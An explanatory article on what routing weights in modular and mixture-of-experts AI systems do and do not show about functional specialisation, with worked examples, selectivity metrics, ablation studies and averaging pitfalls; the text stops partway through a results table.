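# Module Weights and Functional Specialisation in Modular AI Systems

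## What a module weight is and how it is produced

A modular AI system divides its work among separately parameterised components, called modules, and combines their outputs. Some systems have named modules with specific functions, such as perception, memory and reasoning. Others, especially mixture-of-experts language models, have dozens or hundreds of small unnamed networks in each layer. Both kinds usually contain a router, which scores the modules for each input to determine which ones run and how much each contributes. A module's routing weight is the number by which the system multiplies that module's output.

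Routing weights are easy to record and plot as a bar chart, but researchers disagree about whether the chart shows which module does what. A real division of labour among the modules would produce uneven weights, but so would several other things, including how the router learned and how the weights were averaged.

### One question through three modules

A household assistant might have a perception module, a memory module and a reasoning module. If its owner photographs a bookshelf and asks which book has gone missing since last week, the assistant has to identify the titles now on the shelf, recall last week's titles, and compare the two.

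The assistant first encodes the photograph and the question as a list of numbers, the vector x. Each module m receives x and returns a vector, fₘ(x). The router also receives x and computes one score per module, sₘ. The router is usually very simple. In the four open mixture-of-experts models that Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, it is a single table of learned numbers with one row per module, and a module's score is the product of its row and x, plus a constant.

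Scores can be large, small or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to 1:

pₘ = exp(sₘ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The system then adds up the modules' outputs, each multiplied by its weight:

y = Σₘ pₘ fₘ(x)

Suppose the bookshelf question gets a score of 2 for memory, 1 for perception and 0 for reasoning. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Many systems save computation by running only the k modules with the highest scores, which is called top-k selection. With k = 2, the reasoning module does not run for this input.

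| Module | Score | exp(score) | Weight, all three run | Weight, top two run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Perception | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the system rescales the surviving weights to sum to 1, but not all systems do this. The models in Yoon and colleagues' analysis do. The design in *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original softmax values, which here would be 0.67 and 0.24, a total of 0.91. *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026) explains that without rescaling, the combined output shrinks when the scores are nearly equal, because most of the softmax total goes to modules that never run.

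A softmax weight is a module's share of a total of 1, so it depends on the other modules' scores as well as its own. If perception's score drops from 1 to −1, memory's weight (with all three modules running) rises from 0.67 to 0.84, even though the memory module and its score are unchanged. The weight also does not reflect the size of the vector it multiplies, so a module with a low weight and a large output can still change y considerably.

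The bookshelf example is somewhat artificial. The sum combines the outputs of modules that run in parallel, so in a single pass the reasoning module has no lists to compare yet. Systems that need to perform steps in sequence run the router repeatedly. *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) describes a small system of this kind. It has an input module that reads a digit, an incrementer that adds one, and an output module that returns the answer. The router's three softmax weights set how much each module contributes to a shared vector, the workspace. To add 3 to 2, the router should put nearly all the weight first on the input module, then on the incrementer three times, and then on the output module. The router learned such sequences, and test accuracy was 100% when the digits were given as symbols and 90.0% when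 they were given as handwritten images.

### Experts in place of named modules

Most of the evidence about routing weights comes from language models with a different design. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Inside the network, the token is represented by a hidden state, a vector that each layer updates. In an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes all tokens. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many of these networks, called experts, and a router that scores them from the token's hidden state and runs the top k. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) scaled this sparse design up to thousands of experts in a layer, using the same weighted sum as above. The purpose was to save computation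 by giving the model a great many parameters but using only a few of them on any one token.

Some models add shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores. Dai and colleagues used them to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it. Their design adds the shared experts' outputs without a routing weight, so a chart of routing weights omits these experts even though every token uses them.

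Routers also need some pressure to spread the work. Shazeer and colleagues observed that their router tended to settle on the same few experts, and that the imbalance fed itself, because the favoured experts trained faster and so won still more tokens. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a training penalty that pushes the router to use all modules about equally. Dai and colleagues define theirs as

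α Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is expert i's average softmax score, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that select it, scaled so that an even spread gives 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With three experts and one active per token, a perfectly even router has fᵢ = 1 and Pᵢ = 1/3 for each, and the sum is 1. A router that sends everything to a single expert with near certainty has fᵢ = 3 and Pᵢ close to 1 for that expert, and the sum is close to 3. What this pressure does to the meaning of the weights is a separate and longer story.

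The models in the table are on a very different scale from a system with three named modules. Yoon and colleagues list the dimensions of the first four, and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes the last.

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Routed experts active per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | none |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none |
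| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 384 | 6 | 1 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a mixture-of-experts layer in every block, for a total of 23,424 routed experts. No one assigned functions to these experts. Each layer has its own experts and routing, so expert 12 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 12 in the next, and two tokens in the same sentence can take different paths.

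The details of the router vary too. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the softmax with the square root of a softplus, which turns each expert's score into a positive number independently of the others. In its first three mixture-of-experts layers, a fixed hash function that the engineers set before training picks the experts from the token's ID. A chart of expert use in those layers would show perfectly consistent routing, even though no router had learned it.

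Studies of systems with perception and memory modules rely on mixture-of-experts models mostly because these exist at scale. Mixture-of-experts is a common design in current language models, and where the weights are open, anyone with the hardware can log every routing decision and then interfere with it. Systems with named modules tend to be small or not yet built. The one from Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen adds numbers and reports the last digit. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) proposes a fuller system, with separate encoders for sound, images and text, a shared space where their outputs meet, and a routing controller. The accompanying experiment tests one idea from this plan inside an existing language model. Luthra notes that mixture-of-experts routing serves computational efficiency, whereas the proposed controller would pick modules according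 to the input and the task. A result about unnamed experts may well carry over to named modules, but this has to be argued in each case.

### Where differences between modules come from

The argument depends a good deal on how the modules came to differ. A designer can build them differently. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, trained a language model of 6.9 million parameters with four modules. One reads only records of who holds which object, another reads only records of where each person is, and the other two have no memory. A learned softmax over the four modules and an empty option mixes their messages into one broadcast, which all four receive. The two modules with memory are certain to differ in what they can retrieve before training starts, because neither has access to the other's records. But the design doesn't settle how they divide the work. When asked where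 the football is, the system might look up the holder in one module and the holder's location in the other, or one module might work out the whole answer and the other pass it on. Separate memories alone do not rule out the second possibility, since a message can carry facts or a finished answer.

Training can also push modules to specialise. In their handwritten-digit version, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen trained the incrementer from scratch while forcing the correct routing sequence on the system, so that the incrementer was active only at steps that required adding one. The router learned its own sequences afterwards. In large models, the pressure to specialise is usually weaker. *Soft Modality Guided Expert Specialization in MoE VLMs* (2026) adds a term to the training objective of vision-language models that rewards experts for specialising in one kind of input, and reports average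 gains of 0.9% on multimodal tasks and 4.2% on language-only tasks. If the experts in such a model separate images from text, this is weak evidence that experts do so by themselves, because the training objective rewards it.

In many mixture-of-experts models, the experts have the same architecture but separate parameters, and no one designs them to differ. They can still become different, because a token trains only the experts that process it. Two experts with slightly different starting values receive slightly different tokens, each adjusts to what it received, and the router adjusts to both. Shazeer and colleagues found that routing weights diversified on their own as the experts specialised, so they saw no need for a loss to enforce it. Dai and colleagues, however, argued that in later models with 8 or 16 experts in a layer, each expert has to absorb unrelated kinds of knowledge, and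 several experts end up learning the same common material.

DeepSeekMoE changes the architecture without assigning roles to the experts. It splits each expert into smaller ones and runs proportionally more of them. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while choosing 8 of 64 smaller experts allows 4,426,165,368 with the same amount of computation. This gives the experts more room to specialise, but doesn't guarantee that they will do different things.

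### One chart and its rival readings

Suppose someone runs the household assistant on a thousand questions and plots the average routing weights as a bar chart, with memory at 0.5, reasoning at 0.3 and perception at 0.2. The assistant may rely mainly on memory, with some reasoning and a little perception, as the chart suggests, but the same averages could also arise in other ways.

The mix of questions affects a module's average weight. In the routing sequences that Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen used to train their incrementer, an "add 1" problem takes three steps, one for each module, so each has an average weight of 0.33. An "add 9" problem takes 11 steps, nine of them in the incrementer, whose average rises to 0.82, although the modules do the same jobs in both cases. Averaging can also hide differences in routing. Memory, reasoning and perception would average 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if the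 router gave them weights close to those values on every question, or if it gave all the weight to memory on half the questions, to reasoning on three in ten and to perception on two in ten. The router hardly distinguishes between kinds of question in the first case and distinguishes sharply in the second, yet the chart is identical. A load-balancing loss would pull the bars towards a third each, whatever the modules compute. Memory could also have the tallest bar and still be dispensable, if the other two modules can supply what it supplies.

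ElKady and colleagues logged the routing of Qwen3-Omni, a model for text, audio and video with 48 layers of 128 experts, on videos from 13 topic areas. For each kind of input, they compared the sets of experts that ran on different topics, dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 0.97 over the first 28 layers, so the topic made almost no difference to which experts ran there. It averaged 0.88 over all 48 layers, which implies about 0.75 for the last 20 if every layer counts equally. They conclude that the early layers sort tokens by modality and the later ones by meaning. This seems a reasonable description of the routing, but the figures only show which experts ran. An expert that runs on every audio token may be computing something that any of its neighbours could compute.

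Researchers still disagree about whether experts specialise by subject. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) contrast reports of experts that favour particular subject areas with analyses that trace routing mostly to token identity or syntax. They suggest that the expert may be too coarse a unit. Across six models, they ranked single neurons by contribution size and found that the top neurons for a subject overlapped by 58–74% between two samples of that subject and by 15–24% between subjects. These neurons were spread over experts that also served other subjects. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), a pre-registered study of Cohere's model Command A+, states in its subtitle that apparent expert modularity "mostly dissolves" under a causal test.

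Researchers need evidence beyond the weights to choose between the readings, and they often use ablation or probes to get it. Ablation means removing or neutralising a module and measuring what changes, for instance whether the assistant still finds the missing book with its memory module switched off. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a module's internal activity, such as whether a given title was on last week's shelf.

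## What would count as functional specialisation

Someone who calls the household assistant's memory module specialised could mean any of four things. The router may give the module more weight on questions about the past. The module may compute something that the perception and reasoning modules do not. Without the module, the assistant may fail at questions about the past. Or the module's activity may contain information about what was on the shelf last week, whether or not the assistant uses it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one can be true of a system without the others.

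### Four claims behind one word

The claim about routing is the easiest to check. A researcher sorts the inputs by kind, logs the routing weights and compares them across kinds. This measures routing selectivity, the degree to which different kinds of input receive different weights. It is an observational statistic, measured without intervening in the system.

Some selectivity follows from how routers compute their scores. A typical router multiplies a token's hidden state by a table of learned numbers, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that similarity between hidden states is therefore enough to explain similarity in expert use. French prose and Python code usually have quite different hidden states, and even a router filled with random numbers would tend to treat them differently. In that case, the selectivity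 reflects how earlier layers have represented the tokens and reveals little about what the experts do with them.

To find out whether modules compute different functions, a researcher has to give them the same inputs and compare the outputs. The inputs should include some that the router would never send to a given module. Comparing parameters isn't enough, because two networks with different parameters can compute the same function. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) reports a related test on mixture-of-experts models. For each token, it compares the experts that the router chose with another set of the same size and a matched load. The alternatives fitted the token worse in all 18 settings, with a median error 1.283 times that of the actual choice. The experts were therefore not interchangeable, although they came close in one setting, where the ratio was only 1.012.

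An expert's inputs and outputs can also differ in how specialised they are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) scores the two separately in OLMoE-1B-7B. One score reflects how selectively the router sends categories of token to an expert, and the other how far the expert promotes its own niche of vocabulary as the next token. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets may receive tokens from any subject, so its routing score is low, but its effect on the next token is very consistent. In the late layers, the output scores rose sharply, especially with fine-grained categories. This is decent evidence that the experts compute different things, but it doesn't establish that the model would leave brackets open without that expert.

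A single expert may also have several functions. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that routing is highly polysemantic, meaning that one expert processes several unrelated kinds of token. It leaves open whether an expert receives tokens that resemble each other or tokens that need the same transformation. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that different neurons in the same expert ranked highest for different subjects. Differences in routing alone would not produce this result, because a routing weight scales all of an expert's neurons equally for a given token and so does not change their order.

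Whether the system needs a module is a causal question, so answering it requires interventional evidence, which is a measured change in behaviour after someone deliberately alters part of the system. Researchers usually compare how much performance drops on the module's own kind of task with how much it drops on everything else. A general drop shows only that the module matters. If performance doesn't drop, the module may be useless, or the system may have redundancy, where other modules can do what the removed one did.

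The claim about information is the weakest of the four, and testing it requires a probe. A probe might recover book titles from the assistant's perception module only because the photograph passes through it. The reasoning module might encode the same titles, and the assistant might use neither copy.

Functional specialisation, meaning a real division of labour, combines two of these claims: the modules compute different things, and the system depends on each of them for its own kind of task. Selective routing is not part of the definition.

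### Two systems that separate weights from function

Suppose the assistant's three modules are exact copies of one network f, which is large enough to handle perception, memory and reasoning. The router is perfectly selective, giving a weight of 1 to copy A on perception questions, copy B on memory questions and copy C on reasoning questions. But the output is f(x) whichever copy runs, so an engineer could shuffle the router's assignments without changing any answers.

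The effect of removing a copy depends on how the engineer removes it. If the engineer deletes B and lets the router choose between A and C, the assistant answers memory questions as before. If the engineer instead makes B return zeros and the router keeps choosing it, the assistant fails only at memory questions. This failure looks just like specialisation, although B has no ability that A and C lack.

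Now suppose instead that the three modules are different and the router gives each a constant weight of 1/3. Each module returns a useful vector for its own kind of question and a vector of zeros for the others. On a memory question, the output is

y = (1/3)·f_perception(x) + (1/3)·f_memory(x) + (1/3)·f_reasoning(x) = (1/3)·f_memory(x)

The memory module can compensate for the factor of 1/3 by learning to produce outputs three times as large. The three modules have equal weights on every question, but they compute different things, and without the memory module the assistant has no output on memory questions. The routing weights don't reflect this difference because the selection happens inside the modules.

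| Claim | Evidence it needs | Three identical copies | Constant weights of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router treats kinds of input differently | Routing weights sorted by kind of input | True | False |
| The modules compute different functions | Outputs of all modules on the same inputs | False | True |
| The system needs each module for its own task | Removal, with a check on whether others can take over | False if the router can switch | True |
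| Each module carries information the others lack | Probes on every module, given the same inputs | False | True |

Selective weights are therefore neither sufficient for functional specialisation, as the copies show, nor necessary, as the constant weights show. They can still be evidence for it, because training often links routing to function. If memory questions need a different computation from the rest, a module that trains only on them will probably learn to perform that computation. The evidence is stronger the more closely a system fits this description.

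### Measuring selectivity with an activation matrix

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, proposed a set of metrics for comparing the routing of modular systems. They start from an activation matrix A, with one row for each task and one column for each module:

Aᵣₘ = p(module m | task r)

If the router picks one module at a time, the entry is the probability that it picks module m on task r. If all the modules run, it is module m's average share of the weight. The metrics assume R modules and R tasks, and all but one assume that the tasks are equally common.

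Two metrics measure collapse, the underuse of some modules. They use p(m), module m's share of activity over all tasks, and *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* defines them as

Collapse-Avg = R/(R − 1) · Σₘ max(0, 1/R − p(m))

Collapse-Worst = 1 − R · minₘ p(m)

Collapse-Avg and Collapse-Worst are both 0 when all modules get equal use. Collapse-Worst is 1 if any module is never used, while Collapse-Avg is 1 only if a single module gets all the use.

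Alignment is the distance between A and the nearest permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones that pairs each task with exactly one module and each module with exactly one task. A score of 0 means the routing is one-to-one.

Inverse mutual information measures how poorly the choice of module predicts the task. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other:

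I = Σᵣ,ₘ p(m, r) · log [ p(m, r) / (p(m) p(r)) ]

I is at most log R here, so the metric is 1 − I / log R. As with the other metrics, lower is better.

Take three equally common tasks, each with its own favoured module. The rows of A are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Each module gets a third of the activity overall, so the uncertainty about which module is active, before anyone knows the task, is log 3, or 1.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Once the task is known, the remaining uncertainty is

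−(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.64 nats

The mutual information is the difference, about 0.46 nats, or 0.42 of the maximum. So a router that puts 80% of the weight on the "right" module gets less than half the possible score. The inverse metric is about 0.58.

The table compares this router with three others, each with three modules and three equally common tasks. The alignment column gives the summed absolute difference for each row, before further scaling.

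| Routing | Collapse-Avg | Collapse-Worst | Alignment distance per row | Mutual information (nats) | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module per task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.8 on the favoured module | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Constant weights of 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |
| One module for everything | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |

The remaining metric, adaptation, drops the assumption that tasks are equally common. For each mixture of tasks, it sorts the tasks' shares of the data and the modules' shares of the activity from smallest to largest, then adds up the absolute differences between them. If the three tasks make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, the 0.8 router gives its modules 52%, 31% and 17% of the activity, for a total difference of 0.16. With constant weights, the total is 0.53. The metric is the average of this total over many mixtures.

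All of these numbers depend only on the routing and the task labels. The three identical copies get a perfect score on every metric, and the three modules with constant weights have the worst possible mutual information despite a complete division of labour. The metrics measure selectivity well, but the name "specialisation metrics", which Mittal and colleagues gave to three of them, implies that they measure more than selectivity.

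### What the 2022 experiments found

Mittal and colleagues used artificial data because it let them know the correct division of labour in advance. In the simplest version, each example has two numbers and a rule, and the rule fixes how to combine them:

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

Here c is the rule, and each rule has its own α and β. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32, with one module per rule. They trained about 20,000 models, varying the architecture, the model size, the rules and the random starting values.

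They compared four designs, all of which received the rule as part of the input. The first was a single undivided network. The second was an ordinary modular system that learned its routing from the whole input. The third was a modular system that learned its routing from the rule alone, so the two numbers couldn't affect its routing. The fourth was an oracle built to route each rule to its matching module. They also measured random routing as a baseline.

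Mittal and colleagues report that the oracle did best in 61.4% of the experiments. The system that routed by rule alone did best in 20.5%, the undivided network in 10.8% and the ordinary modular system in 7.3%. In a direct comparison, the ordinary modular system beat the undivided network 59.6% of the time, a small advantage. The benefit of perfect routing was largest when there were many rules.

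Random routing had no collapse and scored poorly on specialisation, as expected. The trained routers scored better, but they fell well short of the oracle and left some modules underused. Both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. With enough capacity, the ordinary modular system can represent anything the oracle can, so the problems lay in the solutions that training found.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small, every module ran on every input, and training did not include a load-balancing loss, which Mittal and colleagues suggested as a possible remedy. The most lasting finding seems likely to be that a modular system can fail to learn a good division of labour even when its design allows one. It was also unusually safe to infer function from routing with their data, because the rules required different calculations and each of the oracle's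 modules learned from only one rule. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for the text that a language model processes.

### Separate wiring and separate function

Separating the modules more strictly might make them specialise. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested this with two small recurrent networks, which update their state over several time steps. Each network was a module of 25 neurons and received an image of one handwritten digit. The system had to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit for odd or even.

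They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, compares the connections within modules with what random wiring would give. For this system,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which runs from 0 for full connection between the modules to 0.5 for none.

Researchers have measured functional specialisation in three ways. They trained a probe to read each of two digits from each module. They removed one module's activity and measured how much worse a newly trained readout became at naming each digit. They also measured how similar a module's state remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. Each method scores how strongly a module is linked to each digit, on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is perfect. The module's specialisation is the difference between its two scores. If a probe names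 the module's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time, with chance at 10%, the scaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and the specialisation is 0.4.

In all three methods, specialisation was still weak at values of Q above 0.4 and rose steeply only near the maximum. At Q = 0.4, about 11% of the possible connections between the modules exist, or roughly 69 of 625 in each direction. This is sparse by most standards but ample for a task that needs one bit.

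*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of the work, used modules of 100 neurons and a partly different set of measures. On two of its three measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49. Probing was also a problem, because retraining the full readout made it possible to recover the digits very well even from a network whose recurrent weights were random. Béna and Goodman had to pass each module's output through five neurons before the measure reflected what the module had learned.

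The agreement between the methods is encouraging because probing, removal and correlation bear on different claims. But it comes from one toy system, and the removal test used a new readout instead of the system's own answers. The measures also missed a plausible kind of specialisation. When each module had its own output and the system used the more confident one, often one module came to determine the answer while the other supplied context. The module that determined the answer could recognise both digits, so it scored as unspecialised. Any such score depends on which tasks the researcher chose to look for.

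Specialisation was also stronger when neurons or connections were scarce, and weaker when the two digits tended to match. When both modules received both digits, it appeared mainly if a module was too small to recognise the two by itself. Specialisation also changed over time. With many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, and when only one digit was visible, both modules shifted to processing that digit.

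This suggests that wide channels between an assistant's named modules may weaken specialisation, even where each module has its own inputs. However, Béna and Goodman found stronger specialisation when the two inputs came from different sets of characters, and they expect the same for sound and vision. A perception module and a memory module may have different enough inputs to specialise more easily than two modules that both read digits.

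### Competition during training

Another approach is to make the modules compete for inputs. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier into four modules. For each image, only the module with the strongest activity stayed on. An extra training objective rewarded a clear winner on each image and an even spread of winners over many images. This objective did not use the image labels, although the ordinary classification loss did.

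On a set of 100 image classes, the mutual information between the class and the winning module rose from 0.036 nats in an ordinary network to 0.649 in a second network, out of a possible 1.39 for four modules. Accuracy fell only from 58.77% to 57.84%. A third network, trained to keep its connections within the modules, reached 0.049 nats. This fits Béna and Goodman's finding that structural separation is not an effective way to produce functional separation.

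Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same objective but all four modules left on. Its activity scores became selective too, so a chart of them would have suggested a similar division of labour. But when they kept only the winning module on, it could not reliably do the job by itself, because each module had been able to rely on the other three during training.

Their removal test is the most informative part. They assigned each class to the module that won most often on it, then removed the modules one at a time. In the layer called fc2, accuracy fell by 22.38 percentage points on a removed module's own classes and by 11.39 on the others, a gap of 10.99. The ordinary network, split into four arbitrary blocks, already had a gap of 10.58. The large rise in mutual information in fc2 had therefore brought almost no rise in class-specific dependence. The effect was much clearer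 in the next layer, fc3, where the gap was 18.15 points, against 6.77 for the ordinary network.

With competition in both layers and the same random seed, the mutual information was 0.615 nats in fc2 and 0.307 in fc3. Routing was less selective in fc3, but the gap when modules were removed was larger there, so ranking the two layers by selectivity would have put them in the wrong order for dependence. These figures come from a single seed, and their exact sizes may well change with another.

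## What averaging hides and what it creates

The entries in an activation matrix are averages, and so are the bars in most charts of routing weights. For a set S of N tokens, module m's average weight is

p̄ₘ = (1/N) Σₜ pₘ(t)

where pₘ(t) is the module's weight on token t and the sum runs over the tokens in S. The set might contain one prompt, a thousand prompts for the same task, the text that a model generates in reply, or all of these from several layers and training runs. A chart labelled only "average weight" leaves this open, and the choice can change the result a great deal.

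Suppose the household assistant's memory module gets a weight of 0.8 on every token of a 100-token question and 0.2 on every token of a 2,000-token document. Its average weight over all the tokens is 0.23, because nearly all of them come from the document. Averaging within each text first, and then over the two texts, gives 0.5.

Some statistics discard less information than others. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) counts how often each expert runs in each layer on a single prompt, then divides each count by the layer's total. For a model with 16 layers of 64 experts, this gives 1,024 numbers per prompt. This method keeps prompts and layers separate but still averages over the tokens within each prompt.

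### Steps that cancel out

Suppose the assistant answers the bookshelf question in two steps. It first recalls last week's titles, with a weight of 0.9 on memory and 0.1 on reasoning. It then compares the two lists, with 0.1 on memory and 0.9 on reasoning. Averaging hides this nearly complete switch from memory to reasoning, because both modules average 0.5, as they would if the router gave each of them 0.5 at both steps.

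Computing the entropy at each step before averaging reveals the switch. A 0.9/0.1 split has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the mean over the two steps is also 0.33, while the averaged weights, 0.5/0.5, have an entropy of 0.69. The difference of 0.37 nats is the mutual information between the step and the module, which would be zero for a router with constant weights.

### Tasks that differ in their tokens

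Averaging can also create a pattern that the router never learned. Suppose the reasoning module gets a weight of 0.8 on number tokens and 0.2 on word tokens, whatever the task. Numbers make up 75% of the tokens when the task is checking household bills and 10% when it is summarising a diary.

| Task | Number tokens | Word tokens | Reasoning module's average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking bills | 75% | 25% | 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 |
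| Summarising a diary | 10% | 90% | 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.26 |

The router's only information about the task is the current token, although the chart makes the module look specialised in bills. Token type confounds the comparison because it affects the weight and differs between the tasks. Within each token type, the difference between tasks disappears, since the weight is 0.8 on numbers and 0.2 on words in both. A list of phone numbers could help distinguish a module that responds to number tokens from one that specialises in bills. A module that responds to number tokens should get a high weight on the list, even though there is nothing to work out.

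Real models have experts of this kind. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found one expert that handled 78% of code tokens and 65% of number and mathematics tokens, and another that handled 71% of proper nouns. The second would probably have a high average on history or celebrity news because such texts contain many names. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, object more generally that a label such as "math" applies to a whole corpus, while the router assigns each token separately. A maths problem may be mostly a story about trains, but the usual analysis counts every word of the story as mathematics.

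One remedy is to leave out tokens that could belong to any domain. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) uses equal amounts of Wikipedia text in languages with different scripts, treating each language as a domain. Digits, punctuation and names appear in every domain, so the testbed's reference router assigns only domain-specific tokens to experts by domain. The split is approximate because those tokens are identified by a classifier that names the domain with 79% accuracy.

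Another remedy is to compare tokens that match on the suspected confounder. Function words such as "the" and "were" are also the most common words, so an expert that seems to respond to grammar might be responding to frequency. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested 15 pairs of function and content words whose frequencies differed by less than a factor of two. The router still separated them by grammatical class at every layer, which is good evidence against the frequency explanation for those words.

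The most direct check is to hold the token fixed and change the text around it. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text and ran both through gpt-oss-20b. The experts selected for "apple" in the two texts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. Token type therefore cannot explain all of the model's routing, although it seems to explain much of it in the early layers.

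### Differences that arise by chance

Any two groups of questions will have slightly different average weights, even if the grouping is arbitrary. Suppose the memory module averages 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on three questions about the past and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on three about the present. The group means are 0.6 and 0.4. There are 20 ways to attach the label "past" to three of the six questions, and two of them give a gap of at least 0.2 in that direction. Random labels would therefore produce such a gap one time in ten.

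This is a shuffled-label baseline. With more data, a researcher draws a few hundred or a few thousand random labellings instead of listing them all. The baseline matters more as the number of modules grows. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts in all. If a researcher calls an expert selective whenever its gap exceeds 95% of the shuffled gaps, about 307 experts will qualify even if routing has no connection with the labels. The shuffle should assign labels to whole prompts, because the tokens within a prompt share a subject and a context and aren't independent observations.

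A uniform baseline is easier to draw, but it doesn't separate an expert's preference for a domain from its overall use. *MoE Lens* (2026) plots how often OLMoE's experts receive tokens from different domains, with a line at 12.5%, the rate for 8 active experts out of 64. An expert that receives 30% of the tokens in every domain is far above this line in each of them but has no preference for any. *RouterInterp* avoids this problem by dividing a text source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of all tokens, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. Some randomly chosen experts showed strong spikes on particular sources, but the distribution over the whole layer is a better guide than individual examples.

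However, shuffling doesn't remove confounding. The bills and the diary differ in their tokens, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.26 would easily exceed any gap that shuffled prompts produced. To test for an effect of the task itself, the researcher would have to compare the tasks within each token type and apply the shuffled labels to that comparison.

### Module numbers in different training runs

To test whether a division of labour is reliable, a researcher will train the system several times from different random starting values. If the modules have the same design, their numbering is arbitrary, because swapping two experts, together with their rows in the router's table, leaves every output of the model unchanged. Averaging module 1's weights over the runs can therefore be misleading. Module 1 might get 0.9 on memory questions in one run and 0.1 in the next, where module 2 gets 0.9 instead.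 Both modules then average 0.5, although the system learned the same division of labour in both runs.

The modules therefore need matching first. *Model Merging* (2026) describes pairing the units of separately trained networks either by how similarly they respond to the same data or by how similar their parameters are. In *PRISM*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) matched experts across runs of an image model that learns from three older models, its teachers. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 15 experts, which allow about 1.3 trillion one-to-one pairings between two runs. They used Hungarian matching, which finds the best pairing without trying them all. After matching, every run showed the same pattern, in which different teachers used different groups of experts in the early and middle layers and shared more experts in the deepest layers.

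This is encouraging, but the router in *PRISM* receives the teacher's identity as an input, which makes a stable division easier to learn than in a language model. Matching also inflates the similarity between runs. It selects the best of many pairings, so even two unrelated runs will look somewhat alike after matching. The baseline should go through the same matching as the real data.

This is less of a problem for named modules with different inputs. In He and Wu's four-module system, the same module reads the records of who holds what in every run. The two modules without memory could swap roles between runs if their designs are otherwise the same.

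### The Standing Committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used averages to argue that specialisation is far less common than researchers believe. They tested OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. They sorted the subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, chemistry and the humanities. For each question, they recorded every layer's routing weights at the last token only.

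They looked for groups of experts that serve all the domains, in three steps:

1. Average each expert's weight over the questions in a domain, and rank the experts by this average.
2. Keep the experts that rank among the top k in more than 80% of the domains, where k is the number that the model runs per token. With nine domains, this means at least eight.
3. For each remaining expert, compute the mean and the variance of its rank over the domains. Drop it if another expert does at least as well on both and better on one.

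The experts that remain are the layer's Standing Committee. Wang and colleagues found one in every layer. They write in their abstract that these groups consistently capture "the majority of routing mass", but their layer-by-layer results are more modest.

| Model | Mixture-of-experts layers | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Layers where the share exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
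| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 |
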